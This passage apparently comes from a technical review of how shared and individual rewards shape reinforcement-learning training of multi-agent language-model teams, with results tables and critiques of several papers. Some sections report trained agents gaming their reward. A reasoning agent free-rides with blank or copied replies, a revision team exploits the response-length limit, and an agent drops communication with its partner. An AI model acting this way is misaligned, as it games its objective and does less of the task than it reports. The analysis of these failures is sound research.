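|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, untrained | 63.4 | – | 1.4 |
| One 7B model, fine-tuned | 66.7 | – | 1.4 |
| Two 3B models, untrained, in parallel | 40.1 | 24.0 | 1.1 |
| Two 3B models, untrained, in sequence | 55.2 | 35.2 | 2.0 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 71.2 | 83.7 | 1.5 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns | 75.0 | 86.3 | 2.5 |

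The trained pair scored 75.0% and a fine-tuned model with more parameters than both agents together scored 66.7%, but the pair had extra help because it could revise its code after receiving error reports, while the single model answered once. According to the main text, the reports came from a syntax checker and from running the code. An appendix instead describes Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, reading the tests and suggesting edits.

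With one turn each, the pair's lead shrinks to 4.5 points. On the original HumanEval problems, many of which are hard to divide, the single model beats the pair, 65.6% to 61.6%.

The fairest test of training compares the one-turn MAGRPO pair with two untrained models that worked in parallel from the same prompts. Training raised the pass rate from 40.1% to 71.2%. An untrained main agent often guesses wrongly what the helper function does. Training on the joint reward led the two models to make compatible assumptions without communicating.

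### The divisions of labour that emerged

Liu and colleagues describe four ways in which the trained agents shared the work.

- **Fallback.** The main function calls the helper but contains a second solution in case the helper fails. In one problem, which asks for the larger of two values, the helper crashes when one of them is text. The main function catches the error and solves the problem itself.
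- **Decorator.** The helper does the core work and the main function handles special cases. For example, the helper checks whether a word is a palindrome, and the main function deals with an empty string.
- **Coordinator.** The main function splits the task into pieces and calls the helper on each one, such as every letter of a text whose capitals and small letters it must swap.
- **Strategy filter.** The helper decides which branch the main function should take, for instance by checking whether a number is prime.

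The coordinator and strategy filter patterns can be more efficient, but they fail more easily because the main function depends on the helper. With little training data, the main agent usually used a fallback or decoration pattern instead.

These patterns support the claim that agents can specialise without separate rewards, but the agents' prompts already assigned the two functions, and the reward's cooperation bonus encouraged the main agent to use the helper. A fallback can earn the full bonus even when the main function would have passed every test alone, so a high cooperation score does not show that the helper was useful.

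### The missing comparison

The MAGRPO experiments do not compare shared rewards with individual or role-specific ones. Every multi-agent alternative in the main text is untrained, and the appendix describes the same methods in more detail. Testing the argument against separate rewards would require training the same two models on the same problems with a reward for each agent. Some of the 31-point improvement in programming might well have appeared with separate rewards too.

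According to the appendix, reinforcement learning could also train the pipeline and discussion methods, but training might be unstable because the interactions in these methods are not strictly cooperative. The appendix suggests role-based rewards, citing SPIRAL, as one way to stabilise training.

The returns are also weak evidence of quality, because they are based on the same measures that MAGRPO trained its agents to maximise. On the writing tasks, the return consists entirely of these measures, and no reader or independent judge assessed the texts. On the programming tasks, the return includes the bonus for cooperation. The test pass rate is more informative, because correct code is useful however the agents produced it.

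### Agents that stop contributing

A shared reward makes free-riding possible, and one team of language models developed it. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a maths problem. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both use the same weights with different prompts. The only reward is for the final answer, and every turn receives the same advantage.

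After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or copied what the planner had written. To measure how much a turn influenced the next one, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything an agent had written in that turn and calculated how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

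Before training, both agents had substantial influence, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less than the planner. Adding instructions against trivial replies narrowed the gap but did not close it. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it and 75.6% with the added instructions. Both later scores are within three problems of the first, so the evidence for laziness comes from the influence measurements. These measurements are limited because an agent that misleads its partner also has a large influence.

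#### The part played by the training objective

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the objective in ReMA's version of GRPO, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, $T$, to keep long attempts from dominating. Suppose two attempts share the same opening and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each with an advantage of 0.5. Each turn then has a weight of 0.25 in the short attempt and 0.125 in the long one. Unless the gradients in the long attempt are at least twice as large, the update reinforces the short one more. Attempts with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter early in training, so this weighting would favor them.

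The argument covers only successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that the bias also holds for failures, because the shorter attempt is "penalized less", but their formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −0.5, each turn of the short attempt has a weight of −0.25 and each turn of the long one −0.125, so the short attempt is penalized more. If short and long attempts at a problem succeed equally often, their advantages both average zero. Dividing by the number of turns leaves them at zero, so the division alone can't explain a steady drift towards laziness.

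It does seem to contribute, since removing it reduced the laziness. But some laziness remained, probably because of the shared reward. When the planner can solve a problem alone, a blank reply earns the same reward as a useful one.

#### The remedy

Besides removing the division, Zhang and colleagues added a score for each turn's influence on the next. A single attempt gives an unreliable estimate of this influence, and sampling many continuations of each turn would take too much compute. They therefore group turns that express similar ideas in different attempts and average their influence. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart, because an agent that contributes more can get stuck on its own mistakes. A separate reward teaches it when to restart.

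This complete method appears to have the highest score in the MATH500 comparison, 78.4%, solving 17 more problems than the untrained agents. Its training signal is no longer a purely shared reward, because it combines the team's result with a score for each turn's contribution.

### Unstable updates

A different failure appeared in the experiments behind *Dr. MAS*, in which Feng and colleagues gave each agent its own baseline while keeping one reward for the team. They showed that under a common baseline, the expected squared size of agent $k$'s update is roughly proportional to

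$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all attempts, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are agent $k$'s own, as before. With its own baseline and standard deviation, the factor is always 1.

For example, suppose a team succeeds in seven of eight attempts. A search agent acts once in each success and four times in the failure, because the team keeps looking for evidence. The agent's average reward over its 11 steps is 0.64, while the team's average over the eight attempts is 0.875. The factor is about 2.6, so the agent's updates are typically about 1.6 times as large as they should be. If the search agent acted only in the failed attempt, the factor would be 7.

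Feng and colleagues trained a team of three to answer questions by searching. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. Accuracy over 16 sampled answers per question, averaged across seven sets of questions, was:

| Model size and weights | One agent (%) | Team, common baseline (%) | Team, own baselines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
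| 3B, shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| 3B, separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| 7B, shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| 7B, separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

In the 7B team with separate weights, the agents learned never to call the search agent, even though searching would have increased their reward. Feng and colleagues attribute this to large, erratic updates. Once the verifier stops asking for searches, the search agent also gets no chance to improve, which may have made the mistake permanent. The result resembles the poor equilibrium in the helping game, where neither agent gains by being the first to change.

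This one collapse accounts for most of the reported 15.2% improvement on search, which is the relative gain in the average of the four team results. That average rose by 5.3 percentage points. Without the collapsed team, the relative gain is about 4.8%. On maths, where a solver and a verifier worked together, the gain of 5.6% corresponds to 3.2 points, and no single team accounts for most of it. Separate baselines therefore seem to improve results modestly in most cases and to prevent an occasional collapse.

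### One reward in three kinds of team

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, ran a much broader test. They gave every role the same reward, 1 if the team's final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and trained three kinds of team:

- **Revision.** A generator answers, and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism, for up to three attempts in maths.
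- **Voting.** Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- **Orchestration.** An orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Each team used Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, worked on maths or programming, and either shared weights or had separate weights for each type of role. Across the teams, this makes 36 combinations. All used a separate baseline for each role, as in *Dr. MAS*.

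For comparison, Zeng and colleagues also trained a single model on the correctness of its own answers and then put copies of it into every role of the untrained teams. The results on maths were:

| Team | Model size | Untrained (%) | Trained, separate weights (%) | Trained, shared weights (%) | Model trained alone, in every role (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 0.6B | 11.3 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 32.8 |
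| Revision | 1.7B | 28.7 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| Revision | 4B | 48.2 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Voting | 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| Voting | 1.7B | 31.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Voting | 4B | 53.0 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
| Orchestration | 0.6B | 13.0 | 36.0 | 31.6 | 37.7 |
| Orchestration | 1.7B | 32.1 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 58.5 |
| Orchestration | 4B | 54.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

Training improved every team in both maths and programming. But in voting and orchestration, putting the model trained alone into the team worked as well as or better than training the team together. Taking three answers from that model and counting votes, with no aggregator, beat every trained voting team. At 1.7B parameters, this method scored 57.8%, while the trained team that used about as many tokens scored 50.9%.

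These comparisons matter for the choice of reward because the model trained alone learned from an individual reward, which did not depend on teammates' successes and mistakes, and its skill carried over to the team. Only the revision team with separate weights clearly beat the model trained alone, at all three sizes in maths and at the two smaller sizes in programming. With 4B models in programming, that team scored 30.3%, compared with 39.3% for the model trained alone.

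Zeng and colleagues trained each combination once and chose the best checkpoint on the same problems they used to report accuracy. They treat differences of less than about two points as ties.

#### What each role learned

The revision team developed a joint strategy. Each maths response was limited to 5,120 tokens, and the evaluator learned to send back attempts that hit this limit. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and otherwise to finish later.

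In the 4B team with separate weights, the share of first attempts that hit the limit rose from 4% to 60%. First-attempt accuracy fell from 47% to 40%, but 98% of the attempts that finished were correct, and revision raised the team's accuracy to 75%. A role-specific reward for a correct first attempt would have discouraged this strategy. The shared reward allowed it because an unfinished attempt could still lead to a correct final answer.

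Much of the benefit came from avoiding the limit on response length. When Zeng and colleagues let the 4B model trained alone write up to 15,360 tokens in one response, it scored 76.3%, slightly more than the revision team, and used about half as many tokens. At 0.6B, the team still led by 4.9 points but used more than three times as many tokens.

The evaluator's judgement also mattered less than its role suggests. In the two larger teams, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished attempt worked about as well as the trained evaluator. In the 0.6B team, the trained evaluator did better than the rule, but largely by solving problems itself. In 344 of the 408 cases where revision corrected a wrong first attempt, the evaluator had stated the correct answer before the generator did. An agent rewarded only for the team's final answer can take over a teammate's job if that helps the team.

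The other decision-making roles learned simpler habits. The voting aggregator mostly followed the majority. In the 1.7B team with separate weights, it sided with a two-to-one majority in 177 of 199 cases (89%), up from 73% before training. When the synthesizer wrote only an answer, it usually returned the workers' most common one. When it wrote more, it sometimes solved a problem that all three workers had missed. In the corresponding 1.7B team, it did so in 14% of attempts.

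#### How much damage the shared reward did

Many wrong answers earned the reward because a teammate was right. In maths, 24.8% of rewarded voter answers and 35.6% of rewarded worker answers were wrong. Voters ended up 9.7 points less accurate on average than the model trained alone, and workers 11.8 points.

Late in training, the shared reward widened the gap between the voters in the 1.7B voting team and the model trained alone, but it did not create that gap. Zeng and colleagues tested this by rewarding each voter for its own answer and keeping the team's reward for the aggregator. The voters still fell behind the model trained alone after the team's peak.

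When the roles share weights, the training objective averages over the tokens of each output, so a short verdict can count for as much as a long solution. In the 1.7B voting team, the aggregator wrote only one output in four, and its outputs averaged 163 tokens, compared with 2,241 for a voter's answer. But it supplied between 76% and 90% of the gradient, which left little for the voters to learn from. Giving longer outputs more weight let the team reach 90% of the improvement in 136 steps instead of 281.

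With separate weights, the voters learned faster but later got worse. Accuracy in the 1.7B voting team peaked at 50.9% after 190 steps and fell to 40.7% by step 300. The three voters trained one set of weights, so it received three updates for every one to the aggregator. Accuracy also declined when each voter had its own reward, and even when a single model trained the same way without a team.

When Zeng and colleagues merged the three updates into one, accuracy no longer declined during the training they ran. It kept rising past the original team's peak and finished above that of a single response from the model trained alone. The update schedule therefore caused some of the voting team's poor results in the main comparison, and a designer can change that schedule without changing the reward.

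## Experiments that compare reward schemes on the same task

To test the argument against separate rewards, researchers need to train the same team more than once and change only the reward. Zeng and colleagues came close when they rewarded each voter for its own answer. Four other groups have run related comparisons, but they usually changed something else too.

### How AT-GRPO trains a team

Zhao and colleagues trained their teams with AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), which has three parts. One is the mixed reward from the background section, with $\alpha = 1$. The other two determine which outputs the algorithm compares.

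After the first turn, parallel attempts no longer share a prompt, which is why MAGRPO's baseline becomes less precise. AT-GRPO avoids this by branching at every step:

1. The agent whose turn it is writes four candidate outputs from the same prompt.
2. The algorithm scores each candidate with the mixed reward.
3. It compares each score with the average of the four to get the advantages.
4. It passes the highest-scoring candidate to the next agent. All four serve as training data.

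Two agents with four turns each produce at most 32 outputs per problem. MALT instead generated separate continuations for each draft and critique, so the number of outputs multiplied at each stage.

Because of the last step, the reward determines which situations the team practises on as well as shaping the updates. Zhao and colleagues prove that picking the top scorer is the best policy if a higher score always means at least as good a chance of eventual success. Role rewards can break this condition. In the Sudoku example from the section on writing rewards, a full grid that breaks the rules outscores a correct but unfinished one, so the algorithm would carry the invalid grid forward. The condition also does not cover ties, which are common when the reward records only success or failure.

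These are the main results for the larger model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | One agent, GRPO (%) | Team, untrained (%) | Team, ordinary GRPO (%) | Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights (%) | Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
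| LiveCodeBench | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Ordinary GRPO made the team perform worse than it did without training on every programming and maths benchmark. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which averages over situations that are no longer alike. In Sokoban, the change in sampling and grouping raised the score by 66 points when the agents shared weights, far more than any change of reward did in their experiments.

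### Removing the detailed role rewards

Zhao and colleagues trained the 8B team again with a much simpler reward to address the possible objection that their detailed rewards, such as the shortest-path score in Plan-Path, had made the puzzles too easy. The team's score was 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise, and each agent's own score was 1 for correctly formatted output and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Untrained team (%) | Detailed rewards (%) | Outcome and format only (%) | Change to the team's score |
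|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | Was the share of boxes in place |
| Plan-Path | 71.0 | 93.0 | 89.0 | Was progress towards the goal |
| Sudoku | 72.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | None |

(The untrained scores come from the main results. The table for this test lists them the other way round for Sudoku and Sokoban, apparently by mistake.)

The losses are small and may be due to chance. All the puzzle scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which would be consistent with a test set of 200 puzzles. With 200 puzzles, a fall from 96% to 93% is six puzzles, or about 1.3 standard errors, and the fall in Plan-Path is about 1.4 standard errors. These estimates don't include variation between training runs, and Zhao and colleagues do not report repeated runs for this test.

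In Sokoban and Plan-Path, the test removed partial credit from the team's score at the same time as it removed the agents' role rewards, so either change could explain the drop in performance. Only Sudoku isolates the role rewards, and there the team had almost no room to do better or worse, since even ordinary GRPO reached 99%.

The simpler version did not have a purely shared reward either, because each agent still earned a reward for its own formatting. Formatting had contributed 0.10 to an agent's score, and in the simpler version it contributed 1, as much as solving the puzzle.

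It is also unclear what AT-GRPO's team reward measures for the tool user in Plan-Path. The tool user writes a program that proposes a list of moves, and the planner then decides on the final list. The algorithm scores the tool user's four candidates before the planner acts, but Zhao and colleagues don't specify whose list must reach the goal to count as "success". If it is the tool user's own list, the team reward is really an individual one. If it is the planner's later list, the team reward cancels out across the four candidates, as it can for the tester's, and the tool user learns only about formatting.

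The result still counts against elaborate role rewards, because an 8B team learned these puzzles nearly as well without the shortest-path solver or the deadlock rules. But Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the coder and tester, where the role reward seems more likely to matter because a test affects the program only indirectly. They also did not repeat it with the 1.7B model, which solved only about one Sokoban puzzle in ten even with the detailed rewards.

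### Training together, apart and in swapped roles

Another set of experiments used the 1.7B model on Plan-Path. A single untrained agent solved 5% of the puzzles, and an untrained team solved 10%. After Zhao and colleagues trained the two agents separately, the agents solved 11% and 14.5% alone and 16% as a team. Agents trained together from the start solved 96%. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the weights of these two agents, so that each did the other's job, the score fell to 6%.

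The gap between 16% and 96% is strong evidence for joint training on this task. According to Zhao and colleagues, the tool user learned to write correct search algorithms, while the planner learned to check the program's output and correct the final list. A planner that trains alone never sees a teammate's output, so it can't learn to check it. For voting teams, however, Zeng and colleagues found that a model trained alone did as well as a team trained together, perhaps because each voter solves the whole problem itself.

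The swap shows that the two sets of weights had become specialised, but not that the role rewards caused this. The agents had different prompts and training data, so separate weights would probably have diverged under a shared reward too, as the agents in MAGRPO did. The team didn't need specialised weights to succeed, since a team with one set of weights for both roles also scored 96%.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the reward, because Zhao and colleagues used the same role-specific reward functions for single agents and for teams. They varied whether each agent interacted with its teammate during training.

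Comparisons between whole methods are even harder to interpret. On the maths benchmark GSM8K with a Phi-3 model, Zhao and colleagues' AT-GRPO reached 88.7%, against 81.0% for MAPoRL, which uses a different reward. But the AT-GRPO team, in which one agent had a Python interpreter and the other did the reasoning, scored 84.4% before any training, which was already higher than the score of MAPoRL's trained debaters.

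### Crediting only the role at fault

A designer can also keep one reward and change which agent learns from it. *MRC-MMAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that answers questions about images. A solver searches the web, zooms in on the image and proposes an answer. An inspector, which can't see the correct answer, either accepts the proposal or sends it back with a reason. After a rejection, the solver continues and gives a second, final answer. All roles use the same weights with different prompts.

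The reward is a weighted sum: 0.7 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for valid formatting and up to 0.2 for good inspection. If the formatting is valid, the possible totals are:

| First answer | Inspector | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Rejects | Right | 0.8 |
| Right | Rejects | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Right | 1.0 |
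| Wrong | Rejects | Wrong | 0.2 |

This reward is shared, because every role learns from the same total, but one of its terms scores a single role's decision. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using it. In the full version, the advantage of an attempt applies to every word the model wrote in any role. In the selective version, a rule picks out the responsible role, and the advantage applies only to that role's words. The responsible role is the inspector if it rejected a correct answer, and the solver if it gave a wrong answer that the inspector caught.

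#### The gradient argument

Wang and colleagues argue that the selective version trains the model towards a different goal. Let $A$ be the advantage of an attempt. For each word, there is a direction in which to adjust the weights to make that word more likely. Let $\bar s_{\text{all}}$ be the average of these directions over all the words in the attempt and $\bar s_{\text{role}}$ the average over the selected role's words. Leaving out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the original model, the two updates differ by

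$$g_{\text{role}} - g_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\left[A\left(\bar s_{\text{role}} - \bar s_{\text{all}}\right)\right]$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't bias the update, because a proper baseline doesn't depend on what the model wrote and its effect averages out to zero. The selection rule does depend on what the model wrote, so it can bias the update. It also leaves out words that can affect the reward. The solver's evidence influences whether the inspector accepts an answer, and the inspector's reason influences whether the second answer is any better. Under the selective rule, an inspector that correctly rejects a wrong answer but gives a useless explanation isn't penalized for the explanation.

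The argument proves that the updates differ, but a model can still learn faster from a biased update with less noise. The full version is inexact too, because it divides by the number of words in the attempt, which also depends on what the model wrote.

A more serious problem with the selective rule is that it can reinforce the mistake it singles out. Suppose four attempts at one question earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. In the last attempt, the solver answered correctly, the inspector wrongly rejected the answer, and the solver gave the correct answer again. The average reward is 0.3, so this attempt has an advantage of +0.5. The rule assigns responsibility to the inspector and applies the +0.5 only to the inspector's words, which makes the wrong rejection more likely. The full version also reinforces the rejection, but it reinforces the solver's correct answers too.

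A proper role-specific reward would have given the inspector a low score for that decision. The selective version changes which models learn from the score but leaves the score the same, so it is a poor substitute for role-specific rewards.

#### The results

Wang and colleagues kept the reward and other settings the same in both versions. They report that the selective version had substantially lower training rewards and made fewer tool calls. The solver makes most of the tool calls, so it can lose credit for a useful search when the inspector makes a mistake, but it is still penalized for failed searches. Wang and colleagues show only training curves for this comparison and give no benchmark accuracy for the selective version, so the size of the effect on finished systems is unknown.

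Another of their tests suggests that leaving a role's words out of training does limited harm. Training all the roles of the 7B model gave an accuracy of 64.0% on FVQA-Test, a set of questions that need a web search, compared with 62.2% for training only the solver's turns and 51.1% for no training. If the selective version did much worse than the full one, the likelier cause is that the words to train on were chosen after the outcome was known.

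Wang and colleagues also removed the inspection term from the reward, leaving only the terms for the final answer and formatting. Accuracy fell from 64.0% to 62.3% on FVQA-Test and from 62.0% to 60.2% on MMSearch. The MMSearch percentages are consistent with a set of 171 questions, which would make the difference three questions. The exact weight of the inspection term made little difference in a test with the 8B model, where weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave accuracies between 63.1% and 64.7% after 100 training steps.

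### Rewarding an agent for how it treats its partner

Designers add some reward terms because the team's result leaves out something they care about. *CollabBench* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that learned to cooperate with players of different personalities in Overcooked and in a game about household chores. Only this model was trained. Its partner was played by another language model, which followed profiles such as an anxious player who often sends messages.

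The agent's reward had two parts. The first depended on the pair's result. In the household game it was 1 if they finished within 40 steps and decreased as they took longer, to about 0.37 at 80 steps. The second, called the affective reward, scored the agent's own conduct at each step. The agent lost 0.1 for an invalid action, gained 0.01 for sending a message, and gained up to 0.25 depending on how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic a language model judged it to be.

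The researchers then removed the second part and trained the agent again in the household game. Efficiency still improved greatly, but the agent gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. Its scores for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy dropped sharply.

Part of that drop comes from how the agents are scored. The evaluation deducts up to 2 points out of 5 when an agent sends messages in fewer than 15% of its steps, and the removed reward had included a bonus for sending them. The test removed this bonus, the formatting penalty and the judge's score all at once, so it can't show which of them kept the agent sending messages.

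A study with fifteen human participants avoids the first problem. Each participant played one of three household tasks with the untrained model, the model trained only for efficiency and the fully trained model. Both trained models finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants rated the fully trained model much higher on all three qualities and described the efficiency-only model as efficient but cold. The study had only five people per task and apparently one trained model of each kind, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

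The extra reward doesn't seem to have made the pair noticeably faster. It taught the agent to do something the result did not measure. A designer could have added the same judge's score to a shared reward, so *CollabBench* offers no evidence that agents need separate rewards. It does show that a team reward based only on the finished task can train away communication that a human partner values.

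### Rewarding useful information

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to directly comparing a shared reward with individual rewards. It presents CoSIR, a method for training agents to share what they know. Chen and Lin's group is different from the one behind the retrieval system.

In the training game, two to four agents must choose the best of four options. A table rates each option −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only part of the table, so the agents have to share their ratings and ask for missing ones.

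Because the game is so simple, a program can calculate exactly how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent knows. Let $K_i$ be the ratings that agent $i$ has seen or heard and $y^*$ the option that is really the best. Chen and colleagues define the team's surprisal as

$$\Phi(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

$\Phi$ is zero when every agent has enough information to be certain of the right option. A speaker earns a reward based on how much a message lowers $\Phi$. Suppose a rating raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners. Each listener's surprisal falls by one bit, so $\Phi$ falls by two. Chen and colleagues multiply this by 0.7, because each listener has a 30% chance of missing a message, and subtract 0.01 to discourage repetition, which gives the speaker a reward of 1.39.

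For each request, an agent earns the amount by which a truthful answer would lower the surprisal, up to two bits. Agents also answer privately during the game, and they earn more for choosing an option that is likely given what they know and for adding up their ratings correctly. They never earn a positive reward for inventing a rating, even if it happens to be true.

These are individual rewards with the same formula for every agent, but each agent's reward depends on its effect on the others. The basic reward for a message has the form of a potential-based bonus with $-\Phi$ as the potential, but the adjustments break this form. For instance, if a true rating temporarily misleads the listeners, the speaker loses only the usual 0.01, whereas a potential-based bonus would be negative.

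#### The comparison with a shared outcome

Chen and colleagues also trained a version called Outcome-RL, in which the only reward was for the team's final result. It used the same game, the same starting models and the same demonstrations of how to ask for information. They tested both versions on seven tasks that were not part of the training, such as deciding from scattered facts and solving maths problems in conversation. The average scores were:

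| Starting model | Before training (%) | Final result only (%) | Information rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The information rewards led by 3.0 to 3.6 points. Chen and colleagues ran each evaluation four times, and the variation between those runs implies a standard error of about 0.8 points for each gap, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation. They don't report repeated training runs, but the results agree across three different models, which partly makes up for this.

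The advantage of the information rewards varied by model and benchmark. With Qwen3-8B, it was 7.7 points on HiddenBench, which requires agents to pool private facts, but only 0.7 on SILO-BENCH, which requires them to calculate from data split among them. With Gemma, the outcome reward did slightly better on HiddenBench.

CoSIR and Outcome-RL differ in more than who receives the reward. CoSIR samples 16 candidate messages at each speaking turn and rewards each one according to its own score, while Outcome-RL uses one final result to reward a whole discussion. Training consisted of three rounds of 60 games, so if Outcome-RL played the same number, it had only 180 results to learn from. The gap might shrink with more games, which would average out the noise from teammates. Chen and colleagues have therefore shown that detailed feedback on messages works better than a single final result when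 games are few, but not that the feedback must go to the individual speaker.

The analysis of behaviour compares CoSIR only with the untrained models. Across all three models, a language-model judge found that agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations after training, down from 26.3%, and withheld information in 18.7%, up from 18.5%. The lack of improvement in withholding is surprising because CoSIR rewards agents for sharing, although a separate count showed that they stated more of their private facts on HiddenBench.

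CoSIR's reward has at least ten hand-set constants, needs a language model to extract the ratings from each message, and works only where a program has access to every relevant fact. But Chen and colleagues designed it once, for a toy game, and the benefits carried over to tasks for which nobody had written a reward.

### What a clean comparison would hold constant

Most of these experiments changed how much feedback the agents received as well as who received it. Four versions of the reward would separate the two. Take a coder and a tester, with $R$ for the team's result and $r_c$ and $r_t$ for their own scores:

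| Scheme | Coder's reward | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | $R$ | $R$ |
| Own scores only | $r_c$ | $r_t$ |
| Mixed | $R + r_c$ | $R + r_t$ |
| Pooled | $R + r_c + r_t$ | $R + r_c + r_t$ |

The pooled scheme gives all agents the same reward, which includes every term the designer wrote for the roles. If it did as well as the mixed scheme, role rewards would help because of the extra feedback they provide, and a designer could share them without creating a conflict. If the mixed scheme did better, the reason would be that each agent received its own score without its partner's. Comparing individual with role-specific rewards requires a different team, in which a single rule makes sense for every member, such as three agents that each give a final answer to a maths problem. One version would score each answer for correctness, and another would score one of the agents for catching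 mistakes instead.

The algorithm must also stay the same, and some algorithms would hide the difference between reward schemes. Because AT-GRPO scores an agent's candidates before its teammate responds, the teammate's score would cancel out, and the mixed and pooled schemes would produce identical updates. The comparison must use rewards from complete attempts, in which one agent's output can help or harm the next. The rule for continuing a conversation also should not depend on the reward, as in CoSIR, which picks a candidate at random. Otherwise, agents would train on different situations under each scheme.

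The starting models, prompts, training problems, number of weight updates and choice between shared and separate weights should be the same for every scheme. Each scheme should also get the same amount of tuning, since a mixed reward with a carefully chosen $\alpha$ would have an unfair advantage over a shared reward with default settings. Researchers should judge all four schemes by the team's result on new problems, and use a separate set of problems to choose which version of each model to test. Testing at several points during training would show whether a shared reward only slows learning or leads to a worse final result.

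The task should leave room for improvement, unlike Sudoku at 99.5%, and the untrained team should succeed often enough to learn from result-only rewards.

Finally, each scheme needs several training runs. If scores typically vary by 2 points between runs and the true difference between two schemes is 3 points, about seven runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing four schemes would then take 28 runs, or about two and a half weeks on the hardware Chen and colleagues used, where each run took 15 hours.

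## Calculating each agent's reward from the team's result

The four-way comparison of coder and tester rewards requires a written score for each role. A designer can instead write only the team's reward, then calculate each agent's score by comparing the team's actual result with an estimate of the result without that agent's contribution.

### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's difference reward (2001) is the simplest version. As Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, describe it, the method replaces one agent's action with a fixed default. (This group is different from the ones behind the retrieval system and CoSIR.) If $y_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's outputs and $c_i$ for the default, such as an empty message, agent $i$ receives

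$$D_i = R(x, y_i, y_{-i}) - R(x, c_i, y_{-i})$$

The agent can't influence the second term. If it alone switches from $y_i$ to $y_i'$, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team's:

$$D_i(y_i') - D_i(y_i) = R(x, y_i', y_{-i}) - R(x, y_i, y_{-i})$$

This meets the theory section's condition for separate rewards to be as safe as a shared one. The equilibria are also the same as under a shared reward, including the one in the helping game where neither agent helps.

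The training updates agree on average too. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that subtracting a baseline from the team's reward leaves an agent's expected update unchanged, provided that the agent's own output doesn't affect the baseline. For a fixed baseline $b$, the reason is that an agent's probabilities always sum to 1:

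$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla \log \pi_i(y_i)\right] = b \sum_{y_i} \nabla \pi_i(y_i) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

A difference reward can improve on a shared reward only by reducing noise. With either reward, an agent loses nothing by contributing little when its partner can solve the problem alone.

When agents work in sequence, later agents react to what earlier ones wrote. After removing an agent to calculate the baseline, the training program therefore has to generate the later outputs again. Otherwise the removed agent's work still affects the baseline, and the proof no longer applies.

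### COMA and the Shapley value

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares an agent's action with its own average behaviour instead of a default:

$$A_i = Q(s, y_i, y_{-i}) - \sum_{y_i'} \pi_i(y_i')\, Q(s, y_i', y_{-i})$$

Here $Q$ is a critic, a model that predicts the team's reward. The sum covers every action the agent could have taken while the other agents' actions stay the same. For a robot with five possible moves, the sum requires five predictions. But a language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to score them all, so a program can only sample alternatives.

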